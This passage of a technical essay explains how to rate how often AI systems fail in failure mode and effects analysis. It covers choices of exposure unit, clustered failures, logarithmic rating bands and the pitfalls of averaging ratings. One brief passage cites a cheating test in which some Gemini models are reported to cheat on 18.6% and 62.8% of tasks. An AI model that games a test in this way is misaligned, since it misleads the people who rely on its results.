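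Most real cases lie in between. If failure rates differ between users, using the average p in the formula overstates the share of users who ever see a failure. However the failures are linked, P is at least p and at most n × p. For the lawyer with 5,000 queries a year, P is between 0.01% and 50%.

ChatGPT figures show how much per-message and per-user rates can differ. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages, and 0.07% of users active in a given week, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gizmodo put the total at about 18 billion messages a week, and Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme, cited 800 million weekly users, which gives an average of about 22.5 messages per user per week.

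| Sign in users' messages | Share of messages | Share of weekly users if independent | Share of weekly users, OpenAI's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.22% | 0.07% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.15% |

Assuming independence overstates the share of users by a factor of about three in the first row and more than four in the second. Rounding can't explain this, because the prediction would be 0.11% even if the message rate in the first row were really 0.005%. Heavy use by a few people can't explain it either, unless they send thousands of messages a week, because at such low rates the predicted share is almost proportional to the number of messages. Some of the flagged messages are false positives, but random errors would make the data look more independent.

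These are signs in what users wrote, not failures by the model. But a failure that happens only in these conversations, such as encouraging a delusion, would probably be concentrated in the same small group of users.

One source of clustering is the question itself. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of models that process mortgage applications, paired each question with two different sets of documents. If Gemini got the first version wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as when it had got the first right. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for Mistral, the lowest of the models tested. Independent errors would give a ratio of 1. *MortarBench* concludes that most errors come from consistent false beliefs rather than chance. That may be right, but random guessing on hard questions and correct answers on easy ones would also raise the ratio. The explanation makes little difference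 to an occurrence rating, since a user who keeps asking the same kind of question will keep getting errors either way.

Repeated answers to a single question can still be independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate unknown quantities. Once the average error for the question and run was subtracted, the errors of two answers from the same model were nearly uncorrelated (between −0.010 and 0.032). But the average errors of two models on the same questions had a correlation of 0.827, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. The formula therefore works reasonably well for repeated tries at one question, using that question's p, but poorly for a mixture of questions, using the average p.

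Changing the model may not help much with the worst questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 questions. Each of the 15 worst questions produced high-risk errors in more than half of the models. All 34 models answered the worst question incorrectly, 33 of them with high-risk errors. A hospital that used a second model to check the first would often get the same wrong answer on these questions.

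Failures also cluster within a task or a conversation. *CLASHarness* (2026) runs several checks on each task to grade agents that operate a computer. For at least 12 of its 15 models, tasks tended to pass every check or fail four or more, and fewer fell in between than if failures were independent. Multiplying the pass rates of the separate checks would therefore understate the share of tasks completed without error.

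Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, describe a similar effect over a long session, where an early mistake stays in the conversation and can mislead the model later. They represent this with a hidden state that carries over from one task to the next, and each state has its own success rate. Their experiments with Claude and OpenAI models suggest that ignoring the link between tasks makes reliability estimates overconfident. The estimated p may be about right, but its uncertainty is larger than it would be for the same number of independent responses.

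The serving system can cause clusters too. InfoQ (2025) reported on three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. One of them sent some requests to the wrong servers, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. p would have been higher during the fault than in July or October, so a value measured in one of these periods could not be assumed to hold in the others.

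In the legal research example, the difference between users probably matters most. An immigration lawyer whose cases the search index covers poorly might get an empty search on 20% of questions instead of the average 1%. Invented citations from this cause would then occur on 1 in 125 questions instead of 1 in 2,500, or about 40 times a year for that lawyer instead of 2. If the team knows of such a group, it should give it a separate row, because the average is inaccurate for that lawyer and for most other users.

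### Choosing a unit to get a low rating

The EU AI Act has the same ambiguity. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but does not specify what the probability is counted over. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) compares this to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. The forecast could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, that it will rain over 40% of the area, or that rain is expected for 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain.

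For an AI system, the event could be "this interaction causes harm" or "some interaction causes harm during the year". The first usually has a low probability, but the second is much more likely because the chances accumulate over time and across users. Gasiola and colleagues add that many small harms, such as the effects of single social media posts on mental health, can each look negligible but add up to a serious risk.

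They worry that companies will choose whichever reading suits them, which they call "risk hacking". The Act gives companies a reason to do so. A provider whose system falls in one of the Act's listed high-risk areas can avoid the high-risk classification if the provider's own first assessment is that the system poses no significant risk. A company could also collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero.

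Gasiola and colleagues sensibly recommend requiring estimates under several readings. Each estimate also needs to include its n, since "per year" can mean one user's year or everyone's. A critic can also manipulate the count in the other direction, making almost any popular system look certain to cause harm by counting over enough users. An FMEA team faces a milder temptation to count per sentence, because this will usually produce the lowest rating and the tables allow it.

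### Days, events and alerts

Sometimes the possible units are different events, not smaller and larger amounts of use. In Kucharski's example from the previous section, a model checks the daily news for an event that happens on 1 day in 1,000 and is wrong 1% of the time. That single error rate supports all of these ratings:

| Failure | Counted per | Rate | O, older table | O, per-thousand table |
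| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alert | day | 0.999% | 6 | 7 |
| False alert | alert | 91% | 10 | 10 |
| At least one false alert | year, if independent | 97% | 10 | 10 |
| Missed event | day | 0.001% | 3 | 1 |
| Missed event | real event | 1% | 6 | 7 |

When each day counts as one opportunity, a missed event gets a rating of 1 on the per-thousand table, mainly because the event is rare. People who rely on the monitor to catch a developing crisis care about the 1% of real events it misses, while those who check the alerts care that ten out of eleven are false. Kucharski adds that the amount of checking grows with the number of events tracked. With 100 such events, the model would raise about one false alert a day, and a person would have to look into each one.

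### Stating the unit beside the rating

A good default unit is the smallest piece of output that somebody acts on. For the research assistant that is an answer, and for the medical scribe it is a note. All rows in a worksheet need the same unit if the team wants to compare their ratings. For the news monitor, a day works for both false alerts and missed events, while an alert works only for false alerts. The team can record the false-alert rate per alert as a comment.

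The unit also needs a beginning and an end. For the billing dispute, Zhao ends the conversation when the customer gets an answer, is transferred to a person, gives up or reaches the turn limit. Zhao also requires a rule for scoring each ending. The sample record includes the users, the service version and what counts as a failure.

The team should record each occurrence rating with the table used, the exposure unit, the failure rate per unit and the number of units per user per year. Multiplying the last two gives the expected number of failures per user per year. If the team also reports the share of users affected, it should either measure that share or state that the figure assumes independent failures. For the citation example, the entry would be: "O = 4 (older table), per answer. 1 in 10,000 answers; 5,000 answers per lawyer per year; 0.5 expected failures per lawyer per year; 39% of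 lawyers affected per year if failures are independent."

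## How can logarithmic bands cover six orders of magnitude?

Ten bands can cover six orders of magnitude if the upper limit of each band is about four times its lower limit. Once a team has chosen an exposure unit and measured p, a single formula gives the rating, so the team doesn't need a rule for values between printed rows. For any possible rate, this rating differs from the one in the older FMEA table by at most one point. Unlike that table, the formula has even steps and a range the team can adjust.

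### Building the table

The first choice is the range. A decade is a factor of ten, so a scale from 1 (failure every time) down to 1 in a million covers six decades. If d is the number of decades and k is the number of ratings, each band covers d/k decades. The band ratio (r), which is a band's upper limit divided by its lower limit, is then

r = 10^(d/k)

Dividing six decades equally among ten ratings gives each band 0.6 of a decade, so the ratio r between successive limits is 10^0.6, or about 3.98. Starting from 1 and repeatedly dividing by r gives the limits 0.251, 0.0631, 0.0158 and so on.

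To rate a given p, count the whole bands between 1 and p. The number of decades is −log10(p), and dividing it by 0.6 gives the number of bands. The floor function drops the fraction, and subtracting the result from 10 gives the rating:

O = max(1, 10 − floor(−log10(p) / 0.6))

The "max" keeps the rating from falling below 1. At an error probability of 1 in a million, −log10(p) is 6 and the quotient is 10, so the formula would otherwise give 0.

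| O | Failures per million: more than | Up to and including | Upper limit as 1 in N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 251,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 9 | 63,100 | 251,000 | 4 |
| 8 | 15,800 | 63,100 | 16 |
| 7 | 3,980 | 15,800 | 63 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 3,980 | 251 |
| 5 | 251 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 63.1 | 251 | 3,980 |
| 3 | 15.8 | 63.1 | 15,800 |
| 2 | 3.98 | 15.8 | 63,100 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.98 | 251,000 |

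The next table works through six sample rates and compares the results with the two FMEA tables that list failure rates.

| Rate | −log10(p) | Divided by 0.6 | Whole bands | O | O, older table | O, per-thousand table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 6% | 1.22 | 2.04 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 1% | 2 | 3.33 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
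| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 6.67 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 in a million | 6 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The 6% rate is just under the 6.31% limit, so a rate of 7% would get a 9. The 0.1% rate is exactly on a limit, and the formula assigns it to the lower band. A tiny rounding error in a spreadsheet's logarithm could raise its rating to 6, so comparing p with the printed limits is safer than calculating the logarithm.

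Because the steps are equal, a given improvement has nearly the same effect anywhere on the scale. A tenfold drop in p lowers O by one or two points, and a hundredfold drop lowers it by three or four, until O reaches 1. On the older table, a tenfold drop can lower O by three points near the top but only one near the bottom. Correcting OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was 21 times too low, raises the rating by one point on the older table and by two on this one, from 3 to 5.

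Choosing any two of the number of decades (d), the number of ratings (k) and the band ratio (r) determines the third. For example, bands with a ratio of 2 would need 20 ratings to cover six decades.

### The case for equal ratios

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and consequence on the other. In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine (2012) argues that logarithmic axes separate hazards better than linear ones when the risks cover a wide range, and that they make hazards easier to categorize.

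The eight language-model error rates compared above range from 62.8% to 0.0008%. On a linear scale with ten bands of 10 percentage points each, 62.8% would get a 7, 14.2% would get a 2, and the other six would all get a 1, even though the largest of those six is up to 5,000 times the smallest. In the ten-row logarithmic table, the eight rates get 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 4 and 2.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a team that scores likelihood and cost on logarithmic scales can add the two scores instead of multiplying them. On a matrix with both axes logarithmic, all combinations with the same product lie on a straight line. Levine demonstrates the advantages of such a matrix with a hypothetical example, which doesn't show whether people read the matrix correctly.

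### Published scales with wide bands

At least three published scales already use wide or logarithmic bands for probabilities.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) defines nine likelihood levels, from LL-8 down to LL-0. Its framework adapts a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the likelihood and severity of accidents. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) has five probability levels for hazards and a sixth for eliminated hazards. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia et al., 2021) describes the five likelihood categories in the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of threats such as floods.

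| Scale | Limits between bands, from the top | Band ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI likelihood levels (Wisakanto and colleagues) | 10%, 1%, 0.1%, then 1 in 10,000, 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million | 10 |
| MIL-STD-882E (Department of Defense) | 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 1 in 1 million | 10, 10, then 1,000 |
| National Risk Register (Sutherland and colleagues) | 25%, 5%, 1%, 0.2% | 5 |
| Ten-row table above | 25%, 6.3%, 1.6%, 0.4%, 0.1%, then 1 in 3,980, 15,800, 63,100 and 251,000 | 3.98 |

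The AI levels have the widest range. Wisakanto and colleagues chose coarse bands because exact probabilities would imply false precision for events that have never happened. That reason does not apply to failures that a team has counted in thousands of requests. Those failures need bands because the worksheet takes whole numbers.

Their scale has some faults that a team copying it should correct. LL-1 ends at 1 in 100 million and LL-0 begins at 1 in a trillion, so a probability of 1 in a billion has no level. Neighbouring levels share a limit, so a rate of exactly 1% fits two levels, and there is no rule for choosing between them. The exposure unit is also unclear, because the main text defines the levels over the assessment period, such as a year, while the appendix describes them per attempt.

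Several of the everyday examples meant to help assessors are in the wrong level, which suggests that intuition is a poor guide on a logarithmic scale, even for its designers. The probability of seven heads in a row is 1 in 128, but the example is in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. A double six three times in a row has a probability of 1 in 46,656, which belongs two levels below where it appears. A straight flush (about 1 in 70,000) and four of a kind (about 1 in 4,200) are in each other's levels.

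In MIL-STD-882E, the levels are Frequent (10% or more), Probable (1 to 10%), Occasional (0.1 to 1%), Remote (1 in a million to 0.1%) and Improbable (anything rarer). In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on the standard, Smith (2012) notes that Remote covers three orders of magnitude. Two of Smith's worked examples, a gun firing by accident (1.08 in 10,000) and an unnamed failure (1.3 in a million), are both Remote, although the first is 83 times as likely. The ten-row table rates the gun firing 4 and the unnamed failure 1.

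The Remote band is too wide to be useful for language models. GPT-5.4's rates of harassment (63.4 per 100,000 responses) and unsafe help with self-harm (3.7 per 100,000) in traffic would both be Remote. The National Risk Register scale has a similar problem because its lowest category covers everything below 1 in 500.

The military standard says more about exposure than the other two. The Department of Defense lists the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours and years of service among the possible denominators. The rating also depends on which event is counted. Smith cites 751 rollovers among about 20,000 armoured vehicles, 21 of them fatal, and rates the hazard Occasional from the verbal definitions. On the numerical levels, fatal rollovers (0.1%) would also be Occasional, but all rollovers (3.8%) would be Probable.

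The numerical levels are optional guidance in an appendix, while the mandatory table uses only words. Smith reports that a study for the Defense Department concluded that requiring numbers could lead to wrong conclusions and a false sense of certainty. But the standard says that numerical data are generally preferable when available. The current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the same standard with its first set of changes.

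Safety work on conversational systems does not always connect likelihood categories to measured rates. *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, a doctoral thesis (Aftab, 2025), analyses an automated agent that telephones National Health Service patients after cataract surgery. The agent's worst hazard is failing to refer a patient who reports a warning symptom. The thesis uses a five-by-five health service matrix with likelihoods from "very low" to "very high". Stakeholders agreed on a likelihood of "low" for this hazard after discussing the system's design and safeguards, without using an error rate.

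The thesis instead includes measured performance as a requirement. The component that interprets patients' answers must recognise at least 90% of critical symptoms, so it may miss up to 1 in 10. On its own, that rate would get a 9 on the ten-row table. The agent also asks patients to confirm their symptoms, and human reviewers check uncertain calls and a sample of the rest. If each of those two steps independently caught 90% of the remaining misses, 1 symptom in 1,000 would get through, which rates a 5. Aftab does not report how many misses each step catches, so readers cannot tell whether "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. In an FMEA, the reviewers would count towards the detection rating, not O.

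### Do readers understand the steps?

People may read logarithmic ratings as linear, for example by taking an 8 to mean twice as many failures as a 4. Even experts can make this kind of mistake. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for linear ones.

Sutherland and colleagues tested the problem directly in two preregistered online experiments with 2,699 people in total, matched to the UK population by age and sex. Participants saw hypothetical flood risks on the five National Risk Register categories. They answered basic questions about reading the matrix and 18 harder ones comparing risks, such as which of two risks had the larger reduction in likelihood.

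The first experiment (1,426 people) varied the shape of the matrix. Participants saw a standard matrix with rectangular cells, one with square cells, a "logarithmic" one whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a paragraph of text. Average scores on the comparison questions, out of 18, were 7.60 for the standard matrix, 7.20 for the square-celled one, 7.75 for the logarithmic one and 7.21 for the text. Only the logarithmic matrix did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small.

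The second experiment (1,273 people) also varied the labels. Half the participants saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups read that each level was five times the one before. The average score was 7.61 with the ordinary numbers and 10.39 with the geometric ones. Some of this gain could have come from questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, because the geometric labels nearly show the answer. But most of the effect remained when the researchers excluded those questions.

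Participants who saw the geometric labels did slightly worse on the basic questions, perhaps because the numbers were unfamiliar. Overall, 42% of participants preferred the ordinary labels and 35% preferred the geometric ones, although people who had used the geometric labels were about as likely to prefer them as the ordinary ones.

The shape of the cells mattered much less than the labels. With geometric labels and explanations printed on the axes, the standard matrix scored 10.86 and the logarithmic one 11.05. *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu, reports that the UK's 2020 National Risk Register used the new shape. The leaflet compares 11 correct answers out of 18 for the full redesign with 7 for the usual matrix, but nearly all of that gain came from the labels.

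These results support both the objection and the remedy. Telling people that each step was a factor of five was not enough when they saw the numbers 1 to 5, and even people who saw geometric labels got about 42% of the comparisons wrong. The participants were members of the public, most had no experience of risk matrices, and they compared only one or two risks at a time. FMEA teams may do better with practice, but they must also remember ten levels instead of five.

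For the ten-row table, the equivalent labels would be 1, 4, 16 and so on, up to 262,144, which are harder to take in than 1 to 625. Nobody in these experiments used a scale that long. It is more practical to keep the 1 to 10 rating, which the worksheet needs, and print the limits next to it in failures per million. A fixed denominator also avoids the "1 in N" format, which Sutherland and colleagues dropped after the first experiment because earlier research had found it confusing. Dropping it made no visible difference to their results. The standard matrix with ordinary labels and a separate key scored 7.60 in the second experiment, the same as the standard matrix in the first.

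Colour can also mislead. Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that this tendency was strongest among the most numerate people. An FMEA team that colours its O column could make the same mistake by choosing a small improvement that changes the colour over a larger one that does not.

### Large differences at the top

Logarithmic bands also hide large absolute differences among common failures. If a model handles 100,000 requests, cutting a failure rate from 60% to 30% prevents 30,000 failures but leaves the occurrence rating (O) at 10. Cutting another failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01% prevents 90 failures but lowers O from 5 to 4.

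This is a real drawback, and no choice of equal ratios removes it. The usual defence is that a scale for sorting failures of very different frequency has to measure ratios, because equal-width bands narrow enough to separate 30% from 60% would still put nearly all the rarer failures together. That is a good reason to use the scale for a first ranking, but not to use changes in O to choose between two fixes. To make that choice, the team should compare how many failures each fix would prevent and how serious those failures are.

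A team can reduce the problem by splitting the highest band. The AI levels and MIL-STD-882E both put every rate above 10% in one band. The older FMEA table divides these rates among ratings of 8, 9 and 10, while the ten-row table splits them at 25% into ratings of 9 and 10.

A single band for failure rates above one in ten is reasonable for a weapon or a steering pump, which would need fixing whatever the exact rate. But a physician who checks every draft from an AI scribe might accept hallucinations in 11.5% of notes, the rate in the survey by Taylor and colleagues, and reject a rate of 60%. The ten-row table also separates two models in Gray Swan's cheating test, giving Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%) a 9 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) a 10.

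Two ratings above 10% are probably enough for most worksheets. A team that often works with very high rates could add another division at 50%. If it keeps the 25% limit, eight ratings remain for the 5.4 decades down to 1 in a million. Their band ratio rises from 3.98 to 4.73, which makes the ratings for rare failures slightly coarser. Some quite different rates would still share a rating, such as Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen's 18.6%.

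### Where the scale should end

The lowest band in the ten-row table begins at 1 in 251,000 and has no lower limit in practice, because the formula assigns a rating of 1 to everything rarer. The table therefore does not distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 300,000 from 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million.

Whether a limit of 4 failures per million queries is low enough for a rating of 1 depends on how many queries the system receives. The firm of 50 lawyers in the research example sends 250,000 queries a year, so a rating of 1 means about one failure a year or fewer. That seems a sensible lower end of the scale for most failures at the firm. Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT users send 18 billion messages a week. If each message were one opportunity to fail, the same limit would allow about 72,000 failures a week. A service of that size needs a scale with a lower end, at least for severe failures.

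To move the bottom of the scale, the team replaces the 0.6 in the formula with another band width. Some options for a ten-rating scale follow.

| Band width (decades) | Band ratio | A 10 means more than | A 1 means at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 32% | 1 in 31,600 |
| 0.6 | 3.98 | 25% | 1 in 251,000 |
| 0.667 (two-thirds) | 4.64 | 22% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 1 in 1 billion |

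The two-thirds-decade width is the best choice if a rating of 1 has to mean "one in a million or rarer". Every third limit is a round number: 1%, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The half-decade width has even simpler limits, at roughly 32%, 10%, 3.2% and 1%, but its lowest limit is too high for many rare failures. Whole-decade bands reach very low rates but put everything above 10% in one band. Extending the scale far below the rates that the team can test or estimate from other evidence adds little.

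### Comparing with older worksheets

A custom table makes new ratings hard to compare with old ones. In the original worksheet row for invented citations, switching from the older table to the ten-row table raises O from 4 to 5 and the RPN from 192 to 240, although the assistant has not changed. Someone comparing the two worksheets could mistake the increase for a decline in quality.

The standard tables differ in the same way. The team can rate each row again if the old worksheet recorded p, or convert the rate that the old table prints for each O if it recorded only O. For the older table, converting the printed rates raises ratings 3 through 9 by one point and leaves 1, 2 and 10 unchanged. The conversion is approximate because, under Carlson's rounding rule, a 4 on the older table can represent any rate above 1 in 15,000 and up to 1 in 2,000, and those rates get either a 4 or a 5 on the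 ten-row table.

A team with many worksheets based on the older table has little reason to switch, because the two sets of ratings are close. A team that uses the per-thousand table has more reason to switch, since that table distinguishes less finely among very common and very rare failures. A team starting its first worksheet for a language model has the most reason, as it has no old ratings to preserve. Whichever table it chooses, a team should print the band limits on the worksheet and use the same table for every row.

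## What does a rating leave out?

An occurrence rating doesn't show where a failure rate falls within its band, so it can hide an almost fourfold improvement on the ten-row logarithmic table. Teams can also make serious errors if they average ratings or combine frequency and severity in a single score.

### Changes within a band

Suppose a fix cuts one error rate from 6% to 2%. It prevents 4,000 failures in 100,000 requests, but O stays at 8 because that band runs from 1.58% to 6.31%. Another fix cuts a different error rate from 6.4% to 6.2%. It prevents 200 failures in the same number of requests, but O falls from 9 to 8 because the rate crosses the 6.31% limit. A team that judged the fixes by the change in O would prefer the second, even though it prevents a twentieth as many failures.

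The first fix was a little unlucky. If a rate is equally likely to lie anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, dividing it by c lowers O with probability log10(c) / 0.6, for c up to 3.98 and ratings above 1.

| Cut in the error rate | c | Chance that O falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.11 | 8% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 21% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 67% | 3 | 80% |
| 75% | 4 | 100% |

Halving a failure rate therefore leaves the rating unchanged about half the time. Five successive cuts of 25% reduce the rate by a factor of 4.2, which is enough to lower O by at least one point, but usually only one of the five cuts changes the rating.

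In Asgari and colleagues' experiments on clinical notes, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 in 25 notes between two versions of the instructions to GPT-4, and major omissions fell from 24 to 10. If each error was in a separate note, the hallucination rate fell from 16% to 4% and its rating from 9 to 8, while the omission rate fell from 96% to 40% and its rating stayed at 10. The samples are small, but the ratings would not have reflected 14 of the 17 errors that the new instructions removed.

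Wider bands leave out larger changes in probability. Asgari and colleagues used a "medium" likelihood category that runs from 10% to 60%. They widened the range because outputs vary and some errors are hard to predict. An error whose likelihood dropped from 55% to 12% would stay in that category.

### The loss in bits

Information theory gives a way to compare whole tables. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a table's bands contain shares w1, w2 and so on of all the rates a team might meet, a rating carries on average

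H = −(w1 × log2(w1) + w2 × log2(w2) + ...)

bits. Suppose that the rates have an even spread on a logarithmic axis from 1 in a million to 1. Each band of the ten-row table then contains a tenth of them, and H is log2(10), or 3.32 bits. No other set of ten bands can carry more, because H is highest when all the shares are equal.

In the per-thousand table, what a rating leaves out depends on where the bands begin and end. Under Carlson's rounding rule, each printed rate is the upper limit of its band, except that a rating of 10 also covers all higher rates.

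| O, per-thousand table | Rates covered | Decades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | above 5% | 1.30 |
| 9 | 2% to 5% | 0.40 |
| 8 | 1% to 2% | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.5% to 1% | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.2% to 0.5% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05% to 0.1% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.05% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0001% to 0.001% | 1.00 |

Dividing each width by six gives the shares, and H is then 3.09 bits, the same as for about eight and a half equal bands. Rounding to the nearest printed rate on the logarithmic axis gives 3.04 bits, and rounding down gives 2.92. The older table gives 3.11 bits under Carlson's rule, even though its lowest rating never occurs in this range.

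The difference of about 0.2 bits between the ten-row and per-thousand tables is an average over all six decades, and the gap is larger in some regions. Ratings 1, 2 and 10 of the per-thousand table take up 3.3 of the six decades, and the other seven ratings share the remaining 2.7. A rating of 10 narrows the rate only to a range spanning a factor of 20, compared with a factor of four on the ten-row table. The per-thousand table is finer in the middle. If all of a team's failure rates were between 0.1% and 5%, again spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the per-thousand table would carry 2.3 bits and the ten-row table only 1.6. A team that knows roughly where its rates lie should therefore compare the bands in that region rather than the average over all six decades.

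Any ten-point rating also loses much of the information in the rate itself. If a team knows p to within a factor of 1.2, it has narrowed p to one of about 76 intervals across the six decades, which is 6.2 bits of information. The ten-row rating keeps a little over half of that.

### What an ordinal scale permits

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) is the usual authority on what people may do with such numbers. It defines measurement broadly as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and it classifies scales by how far someone can change the numerals without invalidating the scale.

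| Scale | Changes that preserve it | Summary it adds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | any swap of labels | most common value | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | median, percentiles | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | multiplying by a positive constant and adding another | mean, standard deviation | degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | multiplying by a positive constant | coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by the mean) | length |

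A summary suits a scale if relabelling the scale in a permitted way does not change which set of ratings has the higher summary value. Suppose one assistant has three failure modes rated 5, 5 and 5, and another has three rated 2, 3 and 9. The first has the higher mean, 5 against 4.67. Replacing the ratings with the geometric labels from the ten-row table, which run 1, 4, 16 and so on, keeps the bands in the same order but gives the second assistant the higher mean, 21,852 against 256. The first assistant has the higher median under both sets of labels.

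Stevens was less strict about taking means of ordinal ratings than later textbooks suggest. These means are in error, Stevens wrote, to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal, but banning them would probably do no good because they often lead to useful results. Stevens called this justification a "pragmatic sanction" and asked for caution in drawing conclusions.

FMEA studies use both medians and means to summarize ratings. In *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, a study of how a clinical trial handles its drugs, team members separately scored each failure mode from 1 to 5, and the medians became the final scores. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* compares means. Across 79 failure modes, the average occurrence rating was 2.8 from language models and 3.3 from the expert team, which the study describes as similar.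 On equal logarithmic bands, half a point would be a factor of two in probability. The two averages could also be identical even if the models and the experts disagreed about every failure mode.

Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, argue that FMEA practice arbitrarily "promotes" its ratings by treating ranks as quantities. On their occurrence table, a 4 means "few failures likely" and a 5 means "occasional number of failures likely". The table doesn't define how far apart those phrases are, so the difference between the two ratings has no definite meaning. The same is true of the main design table in the 2019 AIAG & VDA handbook.

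Their objection is much weaker for the ten-row table. Its band limits are known and adjacent limits differ by the same factor, so apart from rounding, its ratings are close to an interval scale for the logarithm of p. Stevens reserves logarithms for ratio scales, and the table meets that condition because it takes the logarithm of p before assigning a rating.

Many statisticians reject Stevens's restrictions altogether. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, collect the main criticisms. One is that real data do not always fit the four types. Percentages, for example, have fixed limits at both ends, so a failure rate of 60% cannot double. Another comes from John Tukey, who objected that a scale falling even slightly short of an interval scale, as the ten-row table does, is treated as merely ordinal.

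The most relevant criticism is that the right summary depends on the question. Velleman and Wilkinson retell a story by the statistician Frederic Lord, in which a professor is accused of selling unusually low football numbers to first-year students. The numbers are only labels, but a statistician reasonably averages them because the complaint is that they are too low. Louis Guttman argued more generally that an analyst doesn't need permission to use a particular statistic, only a statement of what kind of error to minimise.

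The example of the two assistants supports this view, because the median passes Stevens's test but can misrank them by how often they fail. It ranks the first assistant as worse, but if each failure mode can arise on every request, the second will fail far more often. A 9 stands for at least 6.3% of requests, while three 5s add up to at most 0.3%.

### Averaging ratings over traffic

Suppose half of a model's traffic fails at 1 in 10 and the other half at 1 in 100,000. The true failure rate is the average, 5%, which gets an 8 on the ten-row table. Rated separately, the halves get a 9 and a 2, which average 5.5. On this table, 5.5 falls on the limit between the bands for 5 and 6, which is 1 in 1,000. An average of 5.5 would have no meaning on a purely ordinal scale, since Stevens rules out interpolating between the steps. A team that relied on the average rating would expect 100 failures in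 100,000 requests and get about 5,000.

The 1 in 1,000 is meaningful as the geometric mean of the two rates, the square root of their product. Averaging logarithms gives the logarithm of the geometric mean, so averaging ratings on equal logarithmic bands gives a rating that corresponds roughly to the geometric mean of the rates. Velleman and Wilkinson quote the measurement theorist Duncan Luce, who accepted both the geometric and the arithmetic mean for ratio scales, so the choice between them has to depend on the purpose.

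The geometric mean is better for some purposes. If a model update changes the rates of 20 failure modes, some common and some rare, a team may want to know the typical factor of improvement. The arithmetic mean would depend almost entirely on the most common failures. If the occurrence rating O falls by one point on average, the geometric mean of the rates has fallen by a factor of about four, subject to rounding error in the ratings.

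Risk is different because failures add up. The expected number of failures depends on the arithmetic mean of the failure rates, weighted by traffic. The formula for p used this mean to combine difficult requests with the rest. *On Summarizing Group Exposures in Risk Assessment* (Crump, 1998) proposes a test for a similar choice in studies of exposure to hazards. Under this test, the right mean is the exposure that would bring the total risk closest to the population's actual total if everyone had it. For failure rates, the test selects the arithmetic mean, because giving every request the 5% rate leaves the expected number of failures unchanged.

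The geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so, rounding aside, this mistake always makes the model look safer. If two equal halves of traffic have error rates that differ by a factor of R, the true overall rate is (1 + R) / (2√R) times the geometric mean.

| R | Approximate gap in ratings | True rate ÷ geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 5 |
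| 10,000 | 6.7 | 50 |

Averaging ratings does little harm when they are close together but a lot when they are far apart. Ratings for language-model failures are often far apart, since a few difficult requests can cause most of the failures.

In the legal research example, the 1% of questions with an empty search fail 4% of the time, which gets an 8. The rest fail about 1 time in 10,000, which gets a 4. The average rating weighted by traffic is 4.04, which would be entered in the worksheet as a 4, but the true overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, which gets a 5. The unweighted average is 6, which is too high because it counts the rare empty searches as half of all questions.

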